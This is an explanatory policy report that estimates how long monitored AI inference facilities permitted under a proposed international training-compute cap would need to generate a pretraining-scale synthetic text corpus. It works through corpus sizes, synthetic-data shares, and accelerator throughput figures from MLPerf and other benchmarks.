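# How fast permitted AI inference facilities could generate a pretraining-scale synthetic corpus

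## What the estimate is for and how it is set up

A synthetic corpus is text that an AI model writes and a developer can use to train another model. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, first learn from a pretraining corpus, which now usually holds trillions of tokens, the units in which these models read and write. Several proposed international agreements would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model, but would let existing models keep running in declared, monitored data centres, or permitted inference facilities. Those models would keep producing text, so anyone who drafts or polices such a cap may want to know how long a facility of a given size would take to write as much text as developers use to train a leading model. The estimate takes five numbers and one line of arithmetic, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing the numbers.

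### Tokens, training and inference

Software splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or another string of characters. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which may be split into "un", "believe" and "able". OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token, so a trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words. The ratio varies by language and by model, because different models split the same text differently. An estimate that takes its target from one developer's corpus and its generation speed from another developer's model therefore counts tokens in two different ways, but the resulting error is usually small compared with the other uncertainties.

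A model's parameters are the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. During training, the model predicts pieces of text from the corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Pretraining comes first and uses a very large, general corpus. Post-training follows and uses narrower material. Inference means running the finished model to get output. The model repeatedly predicts a likely next token and adds it to the text, without changing its parameters.

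Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Training limits are set in total FLOP, while a data centre's size is given as a rate, often in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, which is 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (the FP16 format).

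### The draft agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Those that name a training cap put it anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Only one of the eight would also gather the chips themselves into monitored facilities. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out its full text, with the United States and China at the head of a coalition of states. The draft is specific enough to calculate with, and these are the limits that matter here:

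| Limit | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | The state must report the training run beforehand, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training above this amount, which includes any further training of a model older than the agreement |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Ban on any training run above this amount |
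| Covered chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must be in declared facilities within 120 days |

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a little below the scale of well-known models of 2025. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, at about 3 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. They chose the cluster size to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, would reach the Monitored Threshold in 7.3 days but need two years to reach the Strict Threshold. A group below the cluster limit could therefore do small training runs unobserved but would find a prohibited one impractical. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) later widened the definition to include any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

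Owners keep their chips after consolidation and may go on using them for permitted work, such as inference, the draft's own example. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where it is and become a monitored facility if its operator can fit the required security and monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents have to move into a manageable number of shared sites. Inspections, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would then be used to check what the chips are doing. Chips that cannot be verified must be switched off.

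The models in these facilities could be stronger than any new model the agreement would let a developer train. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have openly released the weights of many of them, so a ban on using them would not be feasible, and the draft restricts only their further training. Its drafters also judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough that running them would bring superintelligence much sooner. They acknowledge that controlling inference would be more invasive than controlling training, and that it is unclear how hard inference would be to monitor.

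This is a proposal, and no such agreement is in force. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for it does not exist, and the conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), repeats the point. In its *Summary* (2026) of the draft, MIRI does not expect states to adopt the agreement without first taking smaller steps, and it outlines a path that begins with domestic chip tracking and limited exchanges of information.

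The monitoring is not ready either. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier study of verification methods explains that most chips that run AI models can also train them, so an operator's claim to run only inference needs checking. Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. The estimate of how much text a permitted facility could generate assumes that the operator runs only inference and that inspectors can verify this.

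### Why a cap on training leaves the supply of text open

A standard approximation puts the computation in a training run at six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft would require approval for such a run but would not ban it. A lawful training run can therefore use a corpus of full pretraining size if the model is small enough. The cap restricts what a developer does with the text, but it does not directly limit how much text exists or who wrote it, unless the rules also count the computation used to write it.

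Training on text from a strong model is an established practice. Knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", dates to a 2006 paper, according to the USCC, and spares the student much of the training that the teacher needed. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy staff, describes what has changed since the European Union drafted its AI Act. Pretraining then made up 90 to 99% of all training computation and was a reasonable proxy for what a model could do. Developers now rely heavily on distillation and synthetic data, among other methods, and the proxy has been steadily breaking down. A treaty that counts only training FLOP relies on the same proxy. The treaty's drafters could ignore synthetic text from permitted facilities if a facility would need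 a century to write a useful corpus, but they would have to decide what to do about it if a facility would need a month.

### The formula

The time in days is

days = D / (N × r × u × y × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day and the other terms are as follows.

- D is the target: the number of usable tokens that the finished corpus should contain.
- N is the number of accelerators in the facility.
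- r is throughput, the output tokens that one accelerator writes per second, averaged over a large batch of simultaneous requests. It depends on the generator (the model that does the writing) as well as on the chip, so N and r must refer to the same kind of accelerator. Time that the chip spends reading prompts lowers r, because r counts only what comes out.
- u is utilization, the share of the fleet's achievable throughput that goes to this task over the whole period. Ordinary customers, repairs and idle hours all reduce it. This is a different quantity from the "50% utilization" in MIRI's calculation for 16 H100s, which compares a chip's actual arithmetic with its theoretical peak.
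- y is yield, the share of generated tokens that survive filtering and are worth training on. Duplicates, errors and broken passages reduce it. So may hidden reasoning: some models write long working notes before the visible answer, and OpenAI counts these as output tokens. If the maker of the corpus throws the notes away, they belong in r but not in the final count.

This example illustrates the calculation with round numbers that do not describe a real facility. The target is 10 trillion tokens, and the facility has 10,000 accelerators that can each generate 1,000 tokens per second. At full capacity, it generates 10 million tokens per second. If half of that capacity goes to the task, it generates 5 million tokens per second, and if half of the text survives filtering, 2.5 million of those are usable. That is 216 billion usable tokens a day, so reaching the target takes about 46 days. In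 that time, the facility would generate about 20 trillion tokens and discard half of them.

Errors in the terms multiply because the terms themselves are multiplied. Suppose that the true values of r, u and y might each be half or double the assumed ones. (Utilization and yield are each assumed to be one-half, so they can at most double.) If all three are off in the same direction, the estimate of 46 days becomes 6 days or a little over a year. An analyst should therefore report a range and identify the assumption that affects it most. The number of accelerators is the only term that inspectors would get directly under the draft, since each state would have to register the type and quantity of chips in every covered cluster and renew the register at least every 90 days.

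The same arithmetic also works in reverse. An inspector can start from the 90 days between two registers and calculate how much text the facility could have generated in that time, which in this example is about 19 trillion usable tokens. One can also fix the target and vary the number of chips. The example needs about 463,000 accelerator-days, which would take 100,000 accelerators under five days and 16 accelerators 79 years. At these speeds, the unmonitored clusters that the draft allows hardly matter for a corpus of this size, so the question is about large declared facilities.

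### Speed, usefulness and permission

The formula estimates how fast tokens can be produced. It doesn't cover whether the tokens would improve a model or whether anyone is permitted to train on them, though arguments about synthetic data often conflate these questions. Yield partly accounts for usefulness by discounting text that fails a filter, but text can pass every filter and still not improve a model.

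A model trained on another model's output usually remains weaker than that model, as the USCC notes, which suggests that copying alone will not advance capabilities. However, the philosopher Toby Ord has described a loop in which a model uses extra inference on each problem to reach better answers than it would give offhand, and those answers are then used to train a better model of similar size. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way from games against itself. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that the effects on policy depend on whether developers use the new inference computation mainly to serve customers or to train models.

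Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for signs of that loop in public data on models and prices. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance had fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. Models had also been shrinking relative to the size that makes best use of their training computation, which makes them cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions for the loop are in place, but calls the evidence circumstantial and says the data cannot show whether any developer is running it. The evidence also mainly concerns reasoning traces for post-training, which are a much smaller body of text than a pretraining corpus.

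Whether a developer could train on the corpus depends on the text of the agreement. Under the draft, a training run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval, but by the six-FLOP rule a run of that size could cover a 10-trillion-token corpus only if the model had fewer than about 170 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A developer who wanted to train a larger model on the whole corpus would have to report the run, open the training data to inspectors and use only techniques on an approved list. Training an existing model on the corpus would count as post-training, which is banned from 10^23 FLOP, so it would be illegal for any model with more than about 1.7 billion parameters.

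## Setting the target: how large pretraining corpora are

Since 2024, developers of large open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have typically reported pretraining on 12 to 36 trillion tokens. This range is the natural starting point for D, the target corpus size in the time formula. But D can be much smaller, because models write only part of a typical corpus and a developer can train on the same text more than once.

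### Disclosed sizes

Meta pretrained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong et al., 2025) uses that figure as its example of a long training run and presents a dataset built to support one. DeepSeek-V3 followed at the end of 2024 with 14.8 trillion tokens, according to an analysis of its successor by the data-labelling company Kili Technology. In 2025, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion (*Kimi K2*, 2025).

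The corpora for the 2026 releases span much the same range. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, which DeepSeek used to train a smaller model, Flash, and a larger one, Pro. NVIDIA used 20 trillion tokens for the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The American company Arcee AI used 17 trillion for its largest model (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). The most fully documented case is *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is unrelated to Kimi K2 and comes from the Institute of Foundation Models at a university in Abu Dhabi. The institute trained four of its six models on the same 22 trillion tokens and its largest on 15.1 trillion.

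Most of these models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, are therefore a small part of the total, and they largely determine how much computation each token requires.

| Model | Year | Active parameters (billions) | Pretraining tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
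| Llama 3.1, largest version | 2024 | 405 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3, largest version | 2025 | 22 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 | 15.5 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 13 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 | 33 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 55 | 20 |
| K2-Horizon, largest version | 2026 | 23.6 | 15.1 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 2026 | 6.9 | 22 |

Qwen3 still has the highest total in the table, and several developers in 2026 used about half as much. The totals exclude later stages of training, which are much smaller. For example, the largest K2-Horizon model had a later "mid-training" stage of about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text.

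For English, the choice of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, affects these counts only slightly. Sirovatka and colleagues compared five tokenizers and found that one token covered between 4.64 and 4.84 bytes of English web text, a spread of 4%, compared with 37% for Korean. The tokenizer in *Motif 3* (2026) is unusual because it can merge several words into a single token, so the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens correspond to more than 15 trillion in any of the tokenizers its developers used for comparison.

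Developers of open-weight models usually disclose the size of their pretraining corpus but seldom its composition. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 releases with public weights. For 27 of them, the developer gave only limited access to training data and code. The documentation for 23 of those 27 included the size of the pretraining data, and for two it included a breakdown by language. None included a breakdown by subject that met the audit's criteria.

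The leading closed developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do not publish the size of the pretraining corpora for their main models. Google publishes it for its open Gemma models (13 trillion tokens for the largest Gemma 2) but not for Gemini. An analyst setting a target for a closed model therefore has to use a figure from open models, and cannot check how far the closed model's corpus differs from it.

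### How much of a corpus is synthetic

Developers make synthetic pretraining text in two main ways. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, distinguishes them in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025). In the "generator-driven" approach, a model writes new text from what it learned in training, perhaps with only a topic as a prompt. In "source rephrasing", the model rewrites an existing document, for instance as questions and answers. Cosmopedia, a well-known open generator-driven dataset, has about 27 billion tokens in its second version, and rephrased datasets are far larger.

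Su and colleagues at NVIDIA produced one of the first datasets with more than a trillion synthetic tokens. Their dataset, Nemotron-CC, has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are original web text and 1.9 trillion are synthetic. The model that generated the synthetic text, Mistral NeMo, had only 12 billion parameters. Most of that text came from 451 billion tokens of high-quality web pages, which the model rewrote in five ways: as encyclopedia-style prose, question-and-answer pairs, condensed passages, extracts of knowledge and lists of facts. This produced about 1.5 trillion tokens, or more than three for each token of source text.

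NVIDIA's later versions are larger still. The Institute of Foundation Models took about 4.1 trillion tokens of synthetic web text from parts of two of them, Nemotron-CC-v2 and v2.1. It is unclear how much synthetic web text NVIDIA used in Nemotron 3 Ultra. Web text made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion training tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion, but those percentages include both filtered human text and synthetic text.

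Less is published about other models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) mentions hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens for several recent models, including Microsoft's Phi. The paper's own open dataset, FinePhrase, has 486 billion. DatologyAI, which sells synthetic data and so has a commercial interest in the trend, says that Phi-4 built on rephrasing and that the developers of Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 reported substantial use of it or gains from it. It gives no amounts for any of these models.

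Arcee trained Trinity Large, released in 2026, on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a 20-trillion-token mix. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee: about 6.5 trillion of rephrased English web text, 1 trillion in other languages and 0.8 trillion of code. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, it made up roughly 40%, though Sirovatka and colleagues do not state the share.

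*K2-Horizon* states more explicitly that about 10 trillion of its 22 trillion training tokens, or 45%, were synthetic. The share may be higher, because the institute credits its own pipelines with roughly 10 trillion and the corpus also contains text that NVIDIA had rephrased. One of these pipelines retrieved eight web documents for each of about 6 million questions, then asked a model to write about them in many forms, from legal memoranda to lesson plans and counterfactual arguments. This produced 1.1 billion documents with 3.18 trillion tokens. The generator was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which a permitted facility could continue to run.

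A developer has already put together a synthetic corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, but as part of a larger corpus. None of the models in the table is known to have trained on synthetic text alone. Experiments usually mix synthetic and original text too. Niklaus and colleagues used half of each by default, and DatologyAI used 40% synthetic text in its comparisons. The realistic target is therefore a partly synthetic corpus, and a wholly synthetic one is an upper bound. At the K2-Horizon share of 45%, a 15-trillion-token corpus needs 6.75 trillion synthetic tokens and a 36-trillion-token corpus needs about 16 trillion.

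The facility does not have to supply the human-written part of the corpus, or all of the synthetic part. NVIDIA's rephrased datasets and the institute's own synthetic collections are public, so a developer under a training cap would start with several trillion synthetic tokens. New output from a permitted facility would matter to that developer if it were better than the existing text or covered different material.

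### What a training cap implies

The cap sets a second limit on how much text is worth having. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the computation for a wholly synthetic corpus that a model trains on once is approximately

C = 6 × N_t × D

where C is the total in FLOP and N_t is the number of active parameters in the model under training. The subscript distinguishes it from N, the number of accelerators. The six comes from two steps. When the model predicts a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computation, which adds four.

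For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the estimate of about 3 × 10^24 from Scher and colleagues. They put DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, at about 4 × 10^24. This agreement on V3 is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because published estimates of training computation often use the same formula. The formula also omits computation that grows with the length of the text and any training that has to be repeated. The pretraining run for the largest K2-Horizon model went back to an earlier saved version 40 times, once by more than 4,000 steps.

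Solving the formula for D gives the number of tokens a compute cap allows, D = C / (6 × N_t). At the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a model with 8 billion active parameters can train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 90 billion can train on about 1.9 trillion.

A developer's choice within that range depends on what the model is for. A common rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of training computation. At 10^24 FLOP, that ratio gives the 90-billion-parameter model and a corpus of about 2 trillion tokens. Many developers use far more tokens per parameter because a smaller model takes less computation to run. Su and colleagues, for example, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the formula, that run took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the cap.

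Mixture-of-experts models also allow a larger corpus under the ceiling, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. The Institute of Foundation Models trained two models of similar total size on the same 22 trillion tokens. One uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token, and the other uses fewer than 5 billion of its 36 billion. The second nearly matched the first on benchmarks. By the formula, the first needed about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the ceiling, while the second needed about 6 × 10^23. Arcee's Trinity Large, which uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, needed 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the same formula. It would have stayed within the ceiling if Arcee had stopped at 12.8 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion.

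An agreement would have to specify how to count a model's parameters, because the choice can determine whether a training run close to the limit exceeds it. K2-Horizon 7B has 6.9 billion parameters by its developers' main count, which gives 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP for 22 trillion tokens. That count excludes the large table of numbers that converts the model's final state into a choice of token, although using the table also takes computation. Including the table raises the total to about 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the limit.

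The allowance grows in proportion to the cap. A cap of 10^25 FLOP, which is within the range of other proposals, would permit every model in the table except the largest Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fall just under the cap, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Repeating data

A training run can process more tokens than its corpus contains, because a developer can train on the same text several times. Each pass is called an epoch. The appendix to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the "raw" tokens in each source of text, the number of epochs, and the "effective" tokens, which are the product of the two. Developers often disclose effective totals, but a facility would only have to generate the raw tokens.

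Su and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that repeating data brings diminishing returns after about four epochs, compared with training on more unique text. This was one reason Su and colleagues rephrased good web pages instead of repeating them. They also note that about 80% of the text in two popular web datasets, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, consists of near-duplicates. DCLM has 3.8 trillion tokens but only about 1 trillion unique ones, so even a single pass over it repeats much of the material.

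Combining repetition with the synthetic share gives a simple expression for the target:

D = s × T / e

Here T is the total number of tokens in the training run, s is the synthetic share and e is the number of epochs. With a 45% synthetic share and four epochs, D is about 1.7 trillion tokens for a 15-trillion-token run and about 4 trillion for a 36-trillion-token run. Four epochs may be too many for rephrased text, which already repeats the content of its sources. With two epochs, the targets double to about 3.4 and 8 trillion. Repetition saves no training computation, because the model processes every token again on each pass, so the cap still applies to T.

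### Three targets

These considerations leave a wide range for D, so the calculations below use values of 1, 15 and 36 trillion distinct, usable tokens. The last column of the table applies the 10^24 FLOP ceiling to a single pass over the corpus.

| Target (tokens) | What it represents | Largest model under the cap (active parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | A synthetic supplement about half the size of the one in Nemotron-CC | 167 billion |
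| 15 trillion | A wholly synthetic corpus on the scale of those for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 11 billion |
| 36 trillion | A wholly synthetic corpus on the scale of Qwen3's, somewhat larger than DeepSeek-V4's | 4.6 billion |

The 10 trillion synthetic tokens in K2-Horizon fall between the first two targets. Time in the formula is proportional to D, so a facility would need two-thirds as long to generate 10 trillion tokens as to generate 15 trillion.

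## Measuring tokens per second per accelerator

The next term in the formula is throughput, r, the number of output tokens that one accelerator generates per second. Published figures range from about 270 to more than 45,000. Much of that spread comes from the size of the generator, and the rest comes from the chip, the length of the texts, how quickly each user needs a reply, and what each test counts as a token. Simple arithmetic explains these effects and gives upper limits for checking a measurement.

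### Prefill and decode

A model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. In decode, it generates the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. When a model rephrases a web page, prefill covers the instructions and the page, and decode produces the new version.

Either phase takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token. This is the prediction step that accounts for two of the six FLOP in the training formula. It gives an upper limit on throughput:

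r ≤ F / (2 × N_g)

Here F is the accelerator's peak rate in FLOP per second and N_g is the number of active parameters in the generator. A dense 8-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs 16 billion FLOP per token, so an H100 could generate at most about 62,000 tokens per second. For DeepSeek-R1, with 37 billion active parameters, the limit is about 13,400. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, so the true limits are a little lower.

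Prefill can come fairly close to the limit, because the chip reads the model's weights (its parameters) from memory once and applies them to thousands of tokens. Decode usually falls far short, because the chip has to read all the weights that a token uses to write that one token for one user. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, and an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 billion bytes. A single request therefore gets at most about 209 tokens per second, which uses 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

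*InferenceX Articles* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, works through a larger example. A server with eight NVIDIA B200s can read 64 trillion bytes per second. To run GLM-5, a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, with weights stored as 4-bit numbers, it must read about 21 billion bytes per token. One user could therefore in theory get 3,047 tokens per second, or 381 per chip. Real servers are much slower because starting and synchronizing thousands of small computations also takes time. Software written to reduce those delays reached about 500 tokens per second for one user, with weights stored as 8-bit numbers.

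### Batching and stored context

Operators get much higher throughput by running many requests at once. The chip reads the weights once per step and uses them to generate one token for every request in the batch. As long as reading the weights takes most of the time, doubling the batch almost doubles throughput. If an H100 running a dense 16-bit model had to read only the weights, arithmetic would become the bottleneck at around 300 simultaneous requests.

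But each request also brings its own data. For every token in a request, the model stores intermediate results so that it does not have to recompute them at each step. This store is called the KV cache (for "keys and values"), and it grows with the length of the prompt and the output. The chip has to read it at every step, and no two requests with different texts can share it in full. The memory limit on throughput is then

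r ≤ B × M / (W + B × K)

where B is the number of requests in the batch, M is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, W is the size of the weights in bytes and K is the average size of one request's cache. With a small batch, the weights dominate and throughput grows in proportion to B. With a large one, the limit approaches M / K, which depends on the cache and not on the weights at all. The batch cannot grow indefinitely either, since the weights and all the caches have to fit in the chip's memory.

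In the 8-billion-parameter example, an H100 has 80 billion bytes of memory, so 64 billion remain after loading the weights. If the cache takes 150,000 bytes per token, which is typical for a model of this size, and an average request has 1,500 tokens in its cache, the chip has room for about 284 requests. Each step reads the entire memory, which takes 24 milliseconds, and produces one token per request. The limit is therefore about 12,000 tokens per second, less than a fifth of the arithmetic limit.

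Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, measured 6,443 output tokens per second per H100 for Qwen3-8B, a model of this size. Its servers had filled about 98% of the cache space, as the example assumes. The result is about half the calculated limit, a gap that prefill and software overhead can plausibly explain.

Mixture-of-experts models reduce arithmetic per token more than they reduce memory use. A batch of several hundred tokens uses most of the experts, so the chips have to store all the weights and read most of them at every step. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, 18 times as many as it uses for one token. Spreading the experts over many chips helps because each chip then stores and reads a small share of the weights and has more memory left for the cache.

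OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which uses about 5 billion of its 120 billion parameters per token, shows the effect. The model fits on one H100 but leaves space for only about 45,500 tokens of cache, or roughly five requests at the maximum length in Hugging Face's test. When Hugging Face split the model across two H100s, the pair had space for about 810,000 tokens, or 99 such requests. This change and better batch settings raised throughput per chip from 3,138 to 6,117 tokens per second. With the original setup, the same hardware would have taken nearly twice as long to generate a corpus.

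### Work that can wait

Large batches slow each reply, because every request has to wait while the chip processes the others. A chat service therefore limits its batch size to keep replies comfortably fast. Nobody is waiting to read a synthetic corpus as it is generated, so its producer can choose whatever batch size gives the most output.

MLPerf Inference, the industry's standard speed test, measures this difference. The consortium MLCommons runs it and publishes a new round of results about every six months. Its "offline" scenario is the closest match to corpus generation, because all the requests are available from the start and individual replies have no time limit. For DeepSeek-R1, the "server" scenario allows two seconds before the first token and 80 milliseconds for each later one, or 12.5 tokens per second per user. The "interactive" scenario allows 15 milliseconds per token, or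 67 tokens per second.

NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists results for all three from version 6.1 of the test, published in September 2026. Dividing each total by the number of chips gives these rates for DeepSeek-R1:

| Chip | Offline | Server | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 7,300 | 5,600 | 3,300 |
| GB300 | 9,400 | 7,000 | 3,600 |
| Vera Rubin | 16,400 | 16,300 | 9,100 |

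The GB200 and GB300 are successive versions of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, and Vera Rubin is the next generation. A GB300 produces 2.6 times as many tokens in offline work as in interactive service. On Vera Rubin, the looser server limit barely reduces token output.

The gap widens at higher speeds per user. InferenceX, an open-source benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, measures throughput at a range of speeds. In one configuration, raising the speed about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user, cut throughput about 30-fold, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU. The decline is gentler in SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Chip Comparison*, where an NVIDIA H200's throughput falls from 7,241 to 3,143 tokens per second as the speed per user rises from 79 to 191. An analyst who takes r from a fast commercial service will therefore underestimate how quickly the same chips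 could generate a corpus.

### What the MLPerf results measure

The best-documented rates for recent chips come from the April 2026 round of MLPerf, version 6.0. Nebius, which rents out NVIDIA hardware, reports in *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* that a rack of 72 GB300s running DeepSeek-R1 offline generated 673,936 tokens per second, and a server with eight B200s generated 58,582. The next table compares these rates with later results and results for other models, all measured offline.

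| Model | Chips | Round | Tokens per second | Per chip | Submitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 B200 | 6.0 | 58,582 | 7,300 | Nebius |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72 GB300 | 6.0 | 673,936 | 9,400 | Nebius |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72 Vera Rubin | 6.1 | 1,183,327 | 16,400 | NVIDIA |
| gpt-oss-120B | 72 GB300 | 6.0 | 1,046,150 | 14,500 | Nebius |
| gpt-oss-120B | 72 GB300 | 6.1 | 1,197,710 | 16,600 | CoreWeave |
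| Llama 2 70B | 72 GB300 | 6.1 | 1,136,100 | 15,800 | CoreWeave |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 B300 | 6.1 | 171,114 | 21,400 | Cisco |

The tests differ in how much the model has to read and write, which can affect throughput as much as the model's size. Llama 2 70B is dense, so it needs almost twice as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-R1, but it generates 70% more tokens per second on the same kind of chip. Llama 3.1 8B, tested on a close relative of the GB300, has about a ninth of Llama 2 70B's parameters but is only 35% faster. Llama 2 70B's requests have at most 1,024 tokens and its answers average 294, so each request needs little cache.

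For DeepSeek-R1, MLCommons gives an average of 800 input tokens and 3,880 output tokens per request, and the score counts only the output. That output includes the model's reasoning, so the yield is lower if the corpus maker discards it. By contrast, the gpt-oss-120B test has the model summarize medical articles, with an average of 5,000 input tokens and 1,250 output tokens, at a setting that keeps its reasoning short (MLCommons, 2026).

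In the April GB300 results, gpt-oss-120B generated tokens only 1.6 times as fast as DeepSeek-R1, although it has less than a seventh as many active parameters. Total throughput per GB300, including input tokens, was about 73,000 tokens per second in the gpt-oss test and 11,300 in the DeepSeek test, based on average input and output lengths. That ratio of 6.4 is much closer to the ratio of the models' active parameters.

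Of the two main ways of making synthetic text, generator-driven writing is closer to the DeepSeek test because its prompts are short, and rephrasing is closer to the gpt-oss test because its source documents are long.

Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model tested on long documents, generates far fewer tokens per second than any model in the table. NVIDIA reports 271 tokens per second per GB300. The model has about 11 times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-R1 and generates 1/35 as many tokens per second.

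The companies that submit MLPerf results sell or rent the hardware, and their engineers tune it for the test. MLCommons checks the entries and requires the model to keep at least 99% of its original accuracy, which limits how much accuracy a submitter can trade for speed. The Vera Rubin result is a preview entry, a category for systems that are not yet generally available. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026), results from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel are only partly comparable because the companies entered different systems, models and scenarios.

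Tuning alone can change a result by several percent. Nebius's rack ran gpt-oss-120B about 5% faster in the server scenario than offline, even though offline runs have no time limits and should be at least as fast. Software makes a much larger difference over longer periods. NVIDIA reports that DeepSeek-R1's best offline rate on the same GB300 hardware rose from 5,842 to 9,821 tokens per second per chip between September 2025 and April 2026. A facility's possible output can therefore grow by two-thirds in about six months with no change to an inspector's register of its chips.

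The results do support one simplification in the time formula, multiplying r by the number of accelerators. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* gives 99% scaling efficiency for 288 GB300s compared with a single rack of 72. Racks can work on separate documents without exchanging data, so there is little reason for throughput per chip to fall as a facility grows, provided storage and networks keep up.

### Input tokens in throughput figures

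An analyst can easily overstate r by counting input tokens as output. Many InferenceX results, for example, use requests with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so the combined total is about nine times the output.

SemiAnalysis's throughput totals include input tokens, as one of its examples shows. An eight-GPU B200 server handling one request at a time generated 340 tokens per second, or at most 42.5 output tokens per second per chip. SemiAnalysis reports its "total" throughput as 160 tokens per second per chip, so the rest must be prompt tokens.

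The same reading would explain a much larger figure. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* reports 44,489 tokens per second for the B200 when each user receives 50 per second. In the September MLPerf round, the B200 produced about 11,400 output tokens per second on the same model, with shorter prompts and no latency limit. If eight-ninths of the InferenceX figure is input, the output rate is about 4,900, which is consistent with the MLPerf result. Using 44,489 in the time formula would then give a time nine times too short.

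For the H100, SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* gives 8,973 tokens per second at the same speed per user. One-ninth of that, about 1,000, is well below the 6,117 output tokens per second that Hugging Face measured. Hugging Face capped prompt and output together at 8,192 tokens and had no users waiting for responses. A corpus maker who fed the model 8,000 tokens of source text for every 1,000 it wrote would get closer to the InferenceX rate.

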